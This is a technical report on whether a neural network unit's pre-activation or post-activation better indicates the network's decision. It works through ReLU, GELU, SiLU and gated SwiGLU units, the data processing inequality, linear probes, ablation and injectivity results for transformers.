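# Pre-activations and post-activations as indicators of a neural network's decisions

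## The two quantities and what it means to indicate a decision

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of many units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results together with a constant, the bias. This sum is the pre-activation, z. The unit then applies a fixed function, called the nonlinearity or activation function, to z, and the result is the post-activation. The next layer receives only the post-activation. The activation function is needed because a stack of linear layers, however deep, can do no more than a single linear layer.

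Anyone with access to a network's weights can record both a unit's pre-activation and its post-activation, and the two can be very different. For example, a unit with a strongly negative pre-activation may have a post-activation of exactly zero. Which one better indicates the network's decision depends a good deal on what "indicates" means. It also depends on the activation function, since those in current language models treat negative pre-activations differently from older ones.

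### One unit, from sum to effect

A unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.6 and −0.8, and a bias of 0.2 has a pre-activation of 0.6 − 1.6 + 0.2 = −0.8.

The simplest common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces every negative sum with zero, so here the unit outputs 0.

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) proposed a smoother curve, GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution falls at or below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived it from a unit that keeps its input with probability Φ(z) and otherwise outputs zero, so its average output is z · Φ(z). For z = −0.8, Φ(z) is about 0.21 and the output is about −0.17.

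The sigmoid linear unit, SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), has the same form as GELU, with the logistic sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in place of Φ. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) proposed it for game-playing networks. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) found the same family of curves by automated search and named it Swish, z · σ(βz), where β adjusts the steepness. Swish equals SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. GELU is close to Swish with β = 1.702, and Hendrycks and Gimpel use z · σ(1.702z) to approximate it.

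| Nonlinearity | Output at z = −5 | Output at z = −0.8 | Output at z = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| GELU | almost exactly 0 | −0.17 | 0.26 |
| SiLU | −0.03 | −0.25 | 0.24 |

GELU and SiLU turn mildly negative sums into small negative outputs and strongly negative sums into outputs close to zero. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 when z is near −1.28 and rises back towards zero as z becomes more negative, so two different negative sums can yield the same output.

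Now suppose that this unit sits just before the output of a network that picks between options A and B. The unit's outgoing weight is 2 towards the score of A and −1 towards the score of B, so increasing its post-activation by 1 raises A's score relative to B's by 3. Suppose also that the rest of the network gives A a lead of 0.4. With the same pre-activation of −0.8, the winner depends on the activation function. With ReLU, the unit contributes nothing and A wins by 0.4. With GELU, it contributes 3 × −0.17, or about −0.51, and B wins by 0.11. With SiLU, B wins by 0.34.

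Sums in this range are common in at least one network. Ramachandran and colleagues plotted the pre-activations of a trained 32-layer image classifier that used Swish, and a large share of them lay between −5 and 0. They took this as a sign that the dip below zero is an important part of the function. The plot shows that many sums fall where the dip is, but it doesn't show whether later layers depend on the small negative outputs.

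The pre-activation roughly resembles the summed input that a biological neuron receives through its synapses, and the post-activation resembles how fast the neuron fires. Hendrycks and Gimpel mention this "firing rate" interpretation for sigmoid units, which smoothed the all-or-nothing outputs of the earliest artificial neurons. It fits GELU and SiLU poorly because these functions can output negative values, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. It also leaves out membrane potential and the timing of spikes.

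### Plain and gated units in a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Some layers move information between tokens. The others, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, process each token separately and contain the units discussed in this report.

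In a plain MLP block, leaving out the biases and the rescaling of the input that usually comes first, the computation is

MLP(x) = W_out · f(W_in · x)

where x is the residual stream vector, f is ReLU, GELU or SiLU, and W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights. Each row of W_in gives one unit its pre-activation. Each column of W_out is the direction in which that unit writes: the block multiplies the column by the unit's post-activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

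Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a different design in which every unit computes two sums and multiplies them, after only one of them has gone through a nonlinearity. The version with SiLU is SwiGLU:

MLP(x) = W_out · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a single unit, the first sum is the gate value g and the second is the up value u. The unit outputs the gated product h = SiLU(g) · u.

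Shazeer trained each variant to fill in missing stretches of text and cut the gated models from 3,072 to 2,048 hidden units per block to compensate for their third matrix. On held-out text, SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 (lower is better), against 1.679 for plain GELU and 1.683 for plain SiLU. A variant that multiplied two sums with no nonlinearity reached 1.648. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the multiplication, and little from the nonlinearity. However, Shazeer ran each full-length training only once, and shorter repeated runs of some variants differed among themselves by nearly as much as the gap between SwiGLU and the variant with no nonlinearity. Shazeer offers no theory of why the product helps.

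*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that SwiGLU has since spread to the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, which replaces SiLU with GELU.

For a plain unit, "the pre-activation" refers to one number. A SwiGLU unit has four that a researcher could record: g, SiLU(g), u and h. Two of them, g and u, are weighted sums computed before the product, and neither alone determines the output. If g is −0.8 and u is −3, then SiLU(g) is about −0.25 and the output is about +0.74. Both sums are negative but the post-activation is positive, which cannot happen in a plain unit. If g stays the same and u is +3, the output is about −0.74. The four combinations of signs matter in trained models. For most current language models, a statement that a neuron has a "negative pre-activation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which sum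 is negative.

Inconsistent names make this worse. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the three matrices Gate-Proj, Up-Proj and Down-Proj. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, write x_gate and x_in for the two sums, so their "in" value is the up value. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* calls the same thing a "value branch". The open-source library TransformerLens, which many researchers use to record and alter internal values, attaches a named access point, or hook, to each quantity. Its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp module* documents which hook holds which quantity.

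| Quantity | Symbol | Name in GLUScope | TransformerLens hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | g | x_gate | hook_pre |
| Gate after the nonlinearity | SiLU(g) | swish | none of the three listed |
| Up value | u | x_in | hook_pre_linear |
| Gated product | h | final activation | hook_post |

Someone who reuses an analysis from a plain model and still records hook_pre will therefore get the gate value and miss the up value. The hook names also vary with the library version. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the older interface uses the same names for every architecture, while the current default follows each model's own layout and offers the old names only in a compatibility mode. In the current interface, hook_pre corresponds to gate.hook_out.

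### What counts as a decision

In a measurable sense, a network's decision is the option its output favours. A language model multiplies the final residual stream by a final matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To study a choice between "yes" and "no", a researcher subtracts one logit from the other. The sign of the difference gives the decision, and its size shows how strongly the output favours that option.

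Many systems choose their output at random, with higher-scoring options more likely, so the output can differ from the favoured one. Elfwing and colleagues' game-playing agents chose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With two options, the odds of A against B are exp((Q_A − Q_B)/τ), so at a given temperature only the difference in value matters. In the example above, at a temperature of 1, A's lead of 0.4 gives it a 60% chance, and the GELU unit's small negative output lowers this to 47%. A single sampled answer is weak evidence of such a small shift, so the score difference is the better measure where it is available.

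Deliberation is the evaluation of options while the output is still unsettled. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) draws on earlier work that treats the residual stream in the middle layers as an intermediate guess about the next token, which later layers may revise. Suppose the guess at some layer is the word "review". A unit whose input weights match the "review" direction will respond strongly. It strengthens the guess if its output weights point the same way and weakens it if they point the opposite way. Gerstner and Schütze call these effects enrichment and depletion. In all 12 models they examined, the typical neuron leaned towards enrichment in the early layers and towards depletion in the last ones. They worked from the weights alone, so the result describes what the neurons are built to do, not how often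 they do it on real text. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a strongly active unit supports the option it responds to, since near the output the unit may well weaken that option.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, each token of the reasoning is a decision in the narrow sense but also part of the model's deliberation about the answer. Researchers who claim that some internal value predicts "the decision" therefore have to specify which output it predicts and how long before that output they recorded it.

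### Presence, readability and use

"Indicate" can mean at least three things, and a pre-activation can do well on one of them and badly on another.

A quantity contains information about a decision if its value is enough, in principle, to tell the options apart. Suppose a network picks A whenever a certain unit's sum is above −2 and B otherwise, perhaps because other units compute something similar from the same inputs. Sums of −0.8 and −3 then correspond to different decisions, but ReLU turns both into 0, so the information is present in the unit's pre-activation but not in its post-activation. One can often determine this without an experiment by working out which sums the nonlinearity maps to the same value.

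Readability also requires that a simple rule can extract the information. Suppose that a network chooses A exactly when the gate value g and the up value of some SwiGLU unit have the same sign. These two sums determine the choice, but no linear rule can read it from them. The A cases lie in two opposite quadrants of the plane, where both sums are positive or both are negative, and no straight line separates these quadrants from the other two. The post-activation h is the product of SiLU(g) and the up value. Since SiLU(g) has the same sign as g, h is positive exactly when the signs agree, and a threshold at zero recovers the choice. In this example, the post-activation contains less information than the two sums but is the better indicator.

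Researchers usually test readability with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a network's recorded internal values, without changing the network. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained such probes on the post-activations of seven language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to predict properties of the text, such as whether it was French or Python code. It limited each probe to a few units, sometimes just one. A probe for a decision works the same way, with the network's own choice as the label. Success on new examples shows that the information is present and readable, but when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear rule cannot extract. Lists of the texts on which a neuron responds most strongly also give evidence of readability, but it is less rigorous because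 the lists omit texts on which the neuron responds weakly.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a probe too simple to memorise patterns gives a more reliable sign that the network represents a feature explicitly and uses it downstream. The claim about explicit representation is reasonable, because a probe with one or two weights has little capacity to construct the feature itself. Showing that the network uses the feature takes other evidence, since later layers may not use a value that a probe can read accurately. For example, if we set a unit's outgoing weights to zero, its pre-activation and post-activation will track the decision as closely as before but contribute nothing to it.

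To find out whether a network uses a value, a researcher has to change the value and see whether the output changes. The most common method is ablation, which sets an internal value, or part of its range, to zero or another fixed number. In the earlier example, replacing the GELU unit's output of −0.17 with zero restores A's lead of 0.4 and flips the decision from B back to A, so the network was using that small negative number. An ablation that doesn't change the output is harder to interpret, because the residual stream may also carry the same information to later layers.

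Ablation to zero also cannot distinguish the effects of the two quantities. ReLU, GELU and SiLU all map zero to zero, so setting a plain unit's pre-activation to zero has exactly the same effect as setting its post-activation to zero. In a SwiGLU unit, zeroing g, u or h makes the output zero. Such an experiment can show that a unit matters, but not which part of the unit's range the later layers depend on. Finding that out requires a more selective intervention, such as removing only the negative outputs.

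## What a nonlinearity discards and what it makes readable

A unit computes its post-activation from its pre-activation and nothing else. Anything the post-activation reveals about a decision must therefore be present in the pre-activation too, although it may be harder to extract there. Information theory has a general version of this claim. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, on average. If a process computes C from B alone, then I(A; C) ≤ I(A; B) for any A. This is the data processing inequality, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used it to argue that no layer of a network adds information that the layer before it lacked. For a decision D and a single unit with nonlinearity f, it becomes

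I(D; f(z)) ≤ I(D; z)

The two sides are equal if the exact value of z adds no information about D once we know f(z). This is always the case when f never maps two different sums to the same output, as with tanh.

Equality also holds for any f when every layer of a network reads only from the layer just before it. The later layers then compute the scores from one layer's post-activations alone, so these post-activations together determine which option the network favours. Whatever the nonlinearity discarded cannot have affected that choice, though it may have contained information about the correct answer if the network gets it wrong. Transformers don't meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past each MLP block. A single unit's neighbours also carry information past it. One unit's pre-activation, or even a whole block's, can therefore contain information about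 the decision that the post-activation lacks.

### What one unit loses

ReLU keeps positive sums intact and maps all negative ones to zero. As z increases, GELU's output falls from near zero to a single minimum and then rises. *Tempo* (Andoorveedu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) puts the minimum at z ≈ −0.75179, where the output is about −0.17. Every output between −0.17 and 0 therefore comes from two different sums, one on each side of the minimum. For example, z = −0.3 and z = −1.39 both give about −0.115. SiLU behaves the same way around its own minimum. For both functions, an output of zero or more comes from exactly one sum.

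To recover the sum z from a negative GELU output, one only needs to know which side of the minimum z was on. Engineers have used this to save memory. Training requires the slope of the activation function at z, so the software normally stores z for every unit in addition to the output, which the next layer needs. Andoorveedu and colleagues discarded z and kept the output plus a marker for the side. Novikov and Oseledets (2024), in *Inverted Activations*, did this for both GELU and SiLU with one extra bit per value, which cut the memory for training the language model BERT by about 23%. They report no loss of accuracy when fine-tuning BERT, which uses GELU, or Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SiLU. Both methods approximate the slope directly from the output and the marker, because neither function has an inverse with a simple formula.

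In exact arithmetic, GELU loses only one bit, but rounding on a computer can lose more. At z = −10, the output is about −8 × 10⁻²³, which the 16-bit half-precision format stores as zero. In practice, very negative sums therefore produce the same output, much as they do under ReLU.

A gated unit loses more, because it turns two numbers into one. An output of h = 0.5 could come from a gate value of 1 and an up value of 0.68, from 2 and 0.28, or from −1 and −1.86. For any nonzero h, the possible pairs lie on the curves u = h / SiLU(g). If h is zero, the pair can lie anywhere on the two axes. One extra bit is not enough to recover the pair. Knowing g as well as h is enough to recover u, unless g is zero, but knowing u as well as h gives at most SiLU(g), and if that is negative, there are again two possible gate values. How much this ambiguity matters depends on which sign combinations occur in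 trained models.

### What a whole layer keeps

The units in a layer all read the same input, so one unit may keep apart two inputs that another unit merges. The simplest case is a pair of units with opposite weights and biases, so that one has the sum z and the other −z. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU alike,

f(z) − f(−z) = z

If two neurons have pre-activations z and −z, their outputs together preserve z, and a linear probe can recover it by subtracting the second output from the first. For GELU, the difference is z · Φ(z) + z · Φ(−z), which equals z because Φ(z) and Φ(−z) add up to 1. The same argument works for SiLU with σ in place of Φ. For ReLU, one output is always zero and the other is the absolute value of z, so the difference is again z.

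If two SwiGLU units have the same up value u and opposite gate values, g and −g, their outputs h₁ and h₂ differ by g · u. The ratio −h₁/h₂ equals e^g, so anyone who knows both outputs can recover g and then u, unless g or u is zero. Recovering them takes a division and a logarithm, which no linear probe can perform.

GELU layers can preserve information even without opposite pairs. Suppose one unit computes GELU(x) and another computes GELU(2x). The first unit gives the same output for x = −0.3 and x = −1.39, but the second outputs −0.16 and −0.008, respectively. With ReLU, both units would output zero for both inputs, and so would any further units with positive weights and no bias.

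A layer is injective if no two inputs produce the same output. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a ReLU layer with n inputs needs at least 2n units to be injective. If it has exactly 2n, the units must form pairs whose weight vectors point in opposite directions, though the two vectors may differ in length. Units with a negative bias don't count towards the total, since they output zero for every input close enough to zero.

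With random weights, a layer needs to be considerably wider. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) shows that a layer with independent, normally distributed weights and zero biases is injective exactly when every input direction activates at least n units. Any given direction activates about half of the units, but there are infinitely many directions, and injectivity fails if even one of them activates too few. Puthawala and colleagues had shown that, for large layers, injectivity almost certainly fails at 3.3 units per input dimension and almost certainly holds at 10.5. Xie proved that there is a sharp threshold between 4 and 7 and estimated it numerically at about 6.698. This agrees with the value Maillard and colleagues predicted using methods from statistical physics in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023).

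According to Andoorveedu and colleagues, BERT's MLP blocks have four units for every dimension of the residual stream. If Xie's numerical estimate is right, a large random ReLU layer with this ratio will almost certainly map some different inputs to the same output, but those inputs would be unusual. A typical n-dimensional input activates half of the 4n units, which gives 2n equations for n unknowns, more than enough to determine the input. Trained weights aren't random and BERT uses GELU, so this is only a rough guide to how much a real block loses.

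For whole language models, there is a more surprising result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer with smooth activation functions, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. They accept that GELU and normalisation can each merge inputs. Their argument relies on the fact that a model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length has only finitely many possible prompts, while its hidden states lie in a continuous space. It has three steps:

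1. Take two different prompts. The distance between their hidden states is a very smooth ("real-analytic") function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that keep the two prompts apart. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability 1.
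3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of possible weights but cannot squash it onto that thin set. Training therefore preserves the separation.

ReLU has a corner at zero, so the proof does not cover it. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer and expects a similar treatment to be possible for ReLU, but does not develop one.

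The experiments agree with the theory. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states from 100,000 prompts and found none that coincided. They counted two states as identical if they were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without error. Coarse rounding can make states coincide, depending on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no coinciding states when they rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found none at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

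Checking whether information is present in a whole hidden state is therefore a weak test. If the state identifies the prompt, it also determines which next token the model will favour, since the model computes its scores from the prompt in a fixed way. The theorem concerns the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP units, so it does not directly compare their pre-activations with their post-activations. The same reasoning probably applies to a full layer of GELU outputs, which also depend smoothly on the weights. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that only one prompt is correct for each set of hidden states, but that computing it efficiently is difficult. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), it is still an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions that a model uses for its predictions.

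### Why measured information depends on binning and noise

In principle, measuring mutual information on both sides of a nonlinearity would show whether information is still present after it. A long dispute about a related measurement shows why this is hard. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer held about the input during training. They divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all values within a bin as identical. By this measure, networks first learned to predict the label, then went through a long "compression" phase in which their layers lost information about the input. This fitted the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a good network keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest.

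Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the measurement with other activation functions and found no compression phase with ReLU, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) tested more functions with the standard analysis and found compression only with tanh, not with ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus or Swish.

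If the measurement tracked what a nonlinearity discards, the result would be the reverse, because tanh gives a different output for every sum, while ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum. The binning causes the discrepancy. Sums of 2 and 4 give tanh outputs of 0.964 and 0.999. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and contains both, so they count as the same value. As training pushes sums to more extreme values, more outputs land in the outermost bins, and the measured information falls even though the unit still gives different sums different outputs.

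Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made this criticism rigorous. In a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function, the true mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for continuous inputs. For inputs from a finite dataset, it is a constant that almost never depends on the weights. In both cases, it cannot fall during training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller in the original experiment, the curves flattened out at 12 bits, the information needed to pick out one of 4,096 inputs. They concluded that the binned measurements track clustering, or how closely a layer groups inputs of the same class.

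As an alternative, they proposed adding a little random noise to every hidden unit's output so that the mutual information becomes finite and can change. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hardly affected performance (51 errors on average, against 50 without noise), while 0.2 raised errors to 86. But the mutual information then depends on how much noise is added. GELU's outputs at z = −4 and z = −5 differ by about 0.0001, so noise of 0.1 would hide that difference, but it would barely blur the difference of 1 between the two values of z.

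The claim that ReLU networks don't compress has not held up well either. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) analysed the same ReLU network with two kinds of bins and found more compression when the bins adapted to the spread of the values. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the problem of infinite information by training 375 networks in which the hidden units they studied output only 0 or 1. They often found compression late in training, but it wasn't consistently associated with better performance on new data. Even in this setting, an estimate from N examples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, and they judge 10,000 examples to be enough for a reliable estimate only in a layer of about ten units, while an MLP block in a language model has thousands.

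The data processing inequality applies to the exact pre-activation z and post-activation f(z). If a researcher bins them separately or adds noise to each, the altered post-activation is no longer a function of the altered pre-activation, and the inequality may not hold between them. A measured gap in either direction may then come from the choice of bins or noise. It is more informative to compare what one kind of decoder, such as a linear probe, can extract from pre-activations and from post-activations.

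### What a linear probe can read on each side

Alain and Bengio use a photograph of a lion to show that information can be present without being readable. The raw bytes of the image file, printed as rows of hexadecimal digits, contain at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would help a person notice the lion in time. They found that linear probes predict the correct class better from deeper layers of an image classifier, even though those layers cannot contain more information about the class than earlier ones.

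A weighted sum by itself cannot produce this kind of improvement. Let x be the normalised residual stream that enters an MLP block, and let z = Wx + b be the vector of all the block's pre-activations. A linear probe on z has some weights v and a constant c, and it computes

v · z + c = (Wᵀv) · x + (v · b + c)

The right side is a linear probe on x, so a linear probe on x can express any rule that a linear probe on the pre-activations can.

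The reverse holds if W has full column rank, which means that no column of W is a weighted sum of the others. Any probe p · x + q on the residual stream then has a matching probe on the pre-activations, with weights v = W(WᵀW)⁻¹p and constant c = q − v · b. Since Wᵀv = p, the two probes compute the same number for every input. Full column rank requires at least as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. BERT's blocks easily meet this requirement, and random weights that meet it have full column rank with probability 1. For a trained model, we can check the rank of W directly.

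The argument also applies to SwiGLU, since the gate values and the up values are both weighted sums of x. Even a linear probe that reads all of them can compute only what a linear probe on the residual stream could.

Measured accuracies may nevertheless differ a little between x and z. Researchers usually train probes on limited data and penalise large weights, and the same rule may need large weights on z but small ones on x. The equivalence also does not hold for probes limited to a few units, because a single pre-activation measures one direction in the residual stream, which a probe on a few entries of x may not reproduce.

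Post-activations avoid the limit because f transforms each sum nonlinearly before the probe combines them. Suppose x is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the label is "x is further than 0.5 from zero". A threshold on x can be right at most 75% of the time. For example, the rule "x is above 0.5" misses every case below −0.5, which is a quarter of all cases. Suppose the network has two units with the sums x − 0.5 and −x − 0.5. A linear probe on these sums is also a threshold on x, so it can't exceed 75% either. After ReLU, the first unit's output is positive when x is above 0.5 and zero otherwise, and the second's is positive when x is below −0.5 and zero otherwise. Their total is positive exactly when the label is true, so a linear probe on the outputs reaches 100%.

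The nonlinearity can just as easily make a label harder to read. Let z be uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and let the label be "z is above −1". A threshold on z at −1 always gives the right label. ReLU maps every z from −2 to 0 to the same output, and half of these values lie above −1. A reader of the output therefore has to guess in half of all cases and is wrong in half of those, so its accuracy is 75%, no better than always answering "above". The label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and ReLU(z) removes 0.31 of them, because a positive output shows that z is above −1.

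GELU keeps more of the information, but its outputs don't preserve the order of the sums. Outputs between about −0.159 and −0.046 can come from a sum between −2 and −1, where the label is false, or from a sum between −0.54 and −0.10, where it is true. GELU is flatter over the lower range, so more of the sums that produce any given output come from there, and the best guess is "false". That guess is wrong for all the sums between −0.54 and −0.10, which make up 11% of the cases, so the best possible reader is about 89% accurate. It must classify the lowest outputs as true, the middle ones as false and the highest as true. A single threshold can't do that. The best one, at about −0.046, wrongly classifies every sum between −1 and −0.10 as false and is about 77.5% accurate.

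SiLU does better on this label. A single threshold on its output reaches 93.4% accuracy, and no other reader can beat that. SiLU's minimum is at −1.28, so the curve is rising at −1 and separates sums just above the cutoff from those just below it. If the cutoff were −0.75, at GELU's minimum, the accuracy of the best possible reader of GELU's output would drop from 89% to about 84%. The best answer for every output below −0.046 would be "false", which is wrong for sums between −0.75 and −0.10. A single threshold at −0.046 gives the same answers, so single-threshold accuracy would rise from 77.5% to 84%.

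| Label | Quantity | Best linear probe | Best possible reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| x further than 0.5 from zero | x, or both pre-activations | 75% | 100% |
| x further than 0.5 from zero | both ReLU outputs | 100% | 100% |
| z above −1 | z | 100% | 100% |
| z above −1 | ReLU(z) | 75% | 75% |
| z above −1 | GELU(z) | 77.5% | 89% |
| z above −1 | SiLU(z) | 93.4% | 93.4% |

These percentages depend on how the sums are distributed. If z followed a standard normal distribution, 84% of the sums would lie above −1, so always answering "above" would be right 84% of the time. Theorists often assume that pre-activations are normally distributed, but Wolinski and Arbel (2025), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, note that both theory and experiments cast doubt on this for networks of finite width. The examples show that either pre-activations or post-activations can be more readable,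 depending on the label. Probing experiments are needed to determine which are more readable in trained networks.

### How the sum reaches later layers

In a feedforward unit, the weighted sum can affect later layers only through the post-activation. A GELU unit outputs −0.115 whether its sum is −0.3 or −1.39, so changing the sum from one to the other, with the rest of the network held fixed, would change no later value. In the earlier example, where A leads by 0.4 without the unit and each unit of post-activation adds 3 to that lead, both sums reduce the lead to about 0.06 and A still wins.

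A difference in a unit's pre-activation that the nonlinearity discards may still be related to the decision, since neighbouring units and the residual stream may carry the same information to later layers. The pre-activation can therefore predict the decision better than the unit's output does, even though the unit influences the decision only through its output.

The exact sum does affect how the unit would respond to a slightly different input. GELU's slope is about 0.27 at z = −0.3 and about −0.13 at z = −1.39, so a small increase in the sum raises the output at −0.3 and lowers it at −1.39. This is why Andoorveedu and colleagues had to store which side of the minimum the sum was on for training. A researcher also needs this information to work out how a small change to the input would change a decision.

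In a SwiGLU unit, the gate value and the up value affect later computation only through the gated product. This reasoning assumes that a unit keeps no memory of its summed input from one step to the next, so it fails for recurrent and biological neurons that keep one.

The output layer has a nonlinearity of its own. Many networks turn their logits into probabilities with the softmax function, the same exponential rule that the game-playing agents described earlier used to choose actions. At a temperature of 1, it gives option i, with logit l_i, the probability

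p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. As with those agents, only differences matter, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Logits of (5, 3, 1) and (105, 103, 101) therefore give the same probabilities, about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Softmax discards the constant, but it preserves the order of the options and even the exact gaps between their logits, since ln(p_A / p_B) = l_A − l_B. The full set of logits and the full set of probabilities thus determine the choice equally well. A single logit can mislead, however. In these examples an option with a logit of 5 wins and an option with a logit of 103 loses, whereas any option with a probability above 0.5 is certain to be the favourite.

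## Probes trained before and after the nonlinearity

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 and trained them on both sides of a nonlinearity. Their small network recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights across the image, and two fully connected layers, the second of which scored the ten digits. They placed a separate probe before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step (pooling shrinks the image by merging neighbouring values). They trained each probe to predict the correct digit, and used a validation set of 10,000 images to decide when to stop training so that the probe would not overfit.

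In the untrained network, with random weights, the probes' test error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. The biggest drop came at the first ReLU. This is the first step that can help a linear probe, since a convolution only computes weighted sums.

That ReLU also discarded information, but it could still help the probe, which could not use all the information anyway. On its own, the probe could only draw flat boundaries between the digits, but the ReLU outputs let it combine many simple on-off responses into a bent boundary. The loss of information was probably also small, because many random filters take input from the same pixels, and one filter's positive outputs can preserve what another sets to zero.

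After training, the error fell at every step except the pre-activation of the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly. The rise makes sense if that layer has fewer units than inputs, because its weighted sums then drop some directions that the probe had been using. The fall at the convolutions is harder to explain, but early stopping is a likely cause. A trained convolution can enlarge the directions that separate the digits, and a probe with limited training time finds large directions sooner. Small differences in error between two probes can therefore come from how the probes learn.

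The experiment also covers only one small ReLU network, and its labels are the correct digits, which are not always the digits the network chose.

### Sparse probes on GELU units

Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, each using only a few neurons, on language models from the Pythia family, which have plain MLP blocks with GELU. They chose post-activations over pre-activations as inputs because the network maps post-activations linearly to the residual stream, so linear combinations of them have a role in its computation that combinations of pre-activations do not.

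For histograms of single neurons, however, they often plotted the pre-activations, which show the negative range and avoid a large spike around zero. GELU turns every pre-activation below −3 into an output between about −0.004 and 0, so a histogram of outputs would put all of these values into a single bar.

A histogram of a neuron's pre-activations can also mislead. Suppose the pre-activation is about −2 on French text and about −6 on everything else. The histogram would show two well-separated peaks, but later layers receive only the neuron's outputs, which would be about −0.05 and 0.

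The choice between pre-activations and post-activations also matters when researchers rank neurons. A quick method is to subtract a neuron's average value on texts without a feature from its average on texts with it. Gurnee and colleagues used this difference to shortlist neurons before fitting more careful probes. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 3 on a tenth of French tokens and −3 on the rest, while on other text it is always −1. The average pre-activation is −2.4 for French and −1 for other text, so the neuron appears to respond negatively to French. After GELU, the averages are about 0.30 and −0.16, so it appears to respond positively.

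A neuron that separates two classes only by how negative its pre-activations are will rank low on a list based on post-activations. GELU's negative outputs span only 0.17, so the classes' average outputs can't differ by more than that, however far apart their pre-activations are. Such a neuron could rank first by pre-activation and still be left off a shortlist based on post-activations. Leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to find neurons with a large effect, but less so if the aim is to find where the information is.

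For a probe that reads a single neuron, the choice between the pre-activation z and the post-activation GELU(z) often makes no difference. Any positive cutoff on z has a cutoff on GELU(z) that selects the same tokens. For example, a cutoff at z = 1 is equivalent to one at GELU(z) = 0.84. The choice matters when the best cutoff on z is below zero, as in the threshold examples of the previous section.

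Probes trained before and after the nonlinearity can more easily give different results when they read several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. If three neurons have pre-activations of 3, 3 and −6, the pre-activations add up to 0, while the GELU outputs add up to about 6. The strongly negative pre-activation cancels the evidence from the other two neurons, but its GELU output is close to zero and barely changes the total.

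Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to read single neurons. Using 21 compound words such as "social security", they compared the 50 most predictive neurons in a layer with the 50 most predictive random mixtures of neurons, and the single neurons did better. They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately and so makes the units' own axes special. Since z and GELU(z) belong to the same unit, single pre-activations might well do better than random mixtures of them too.

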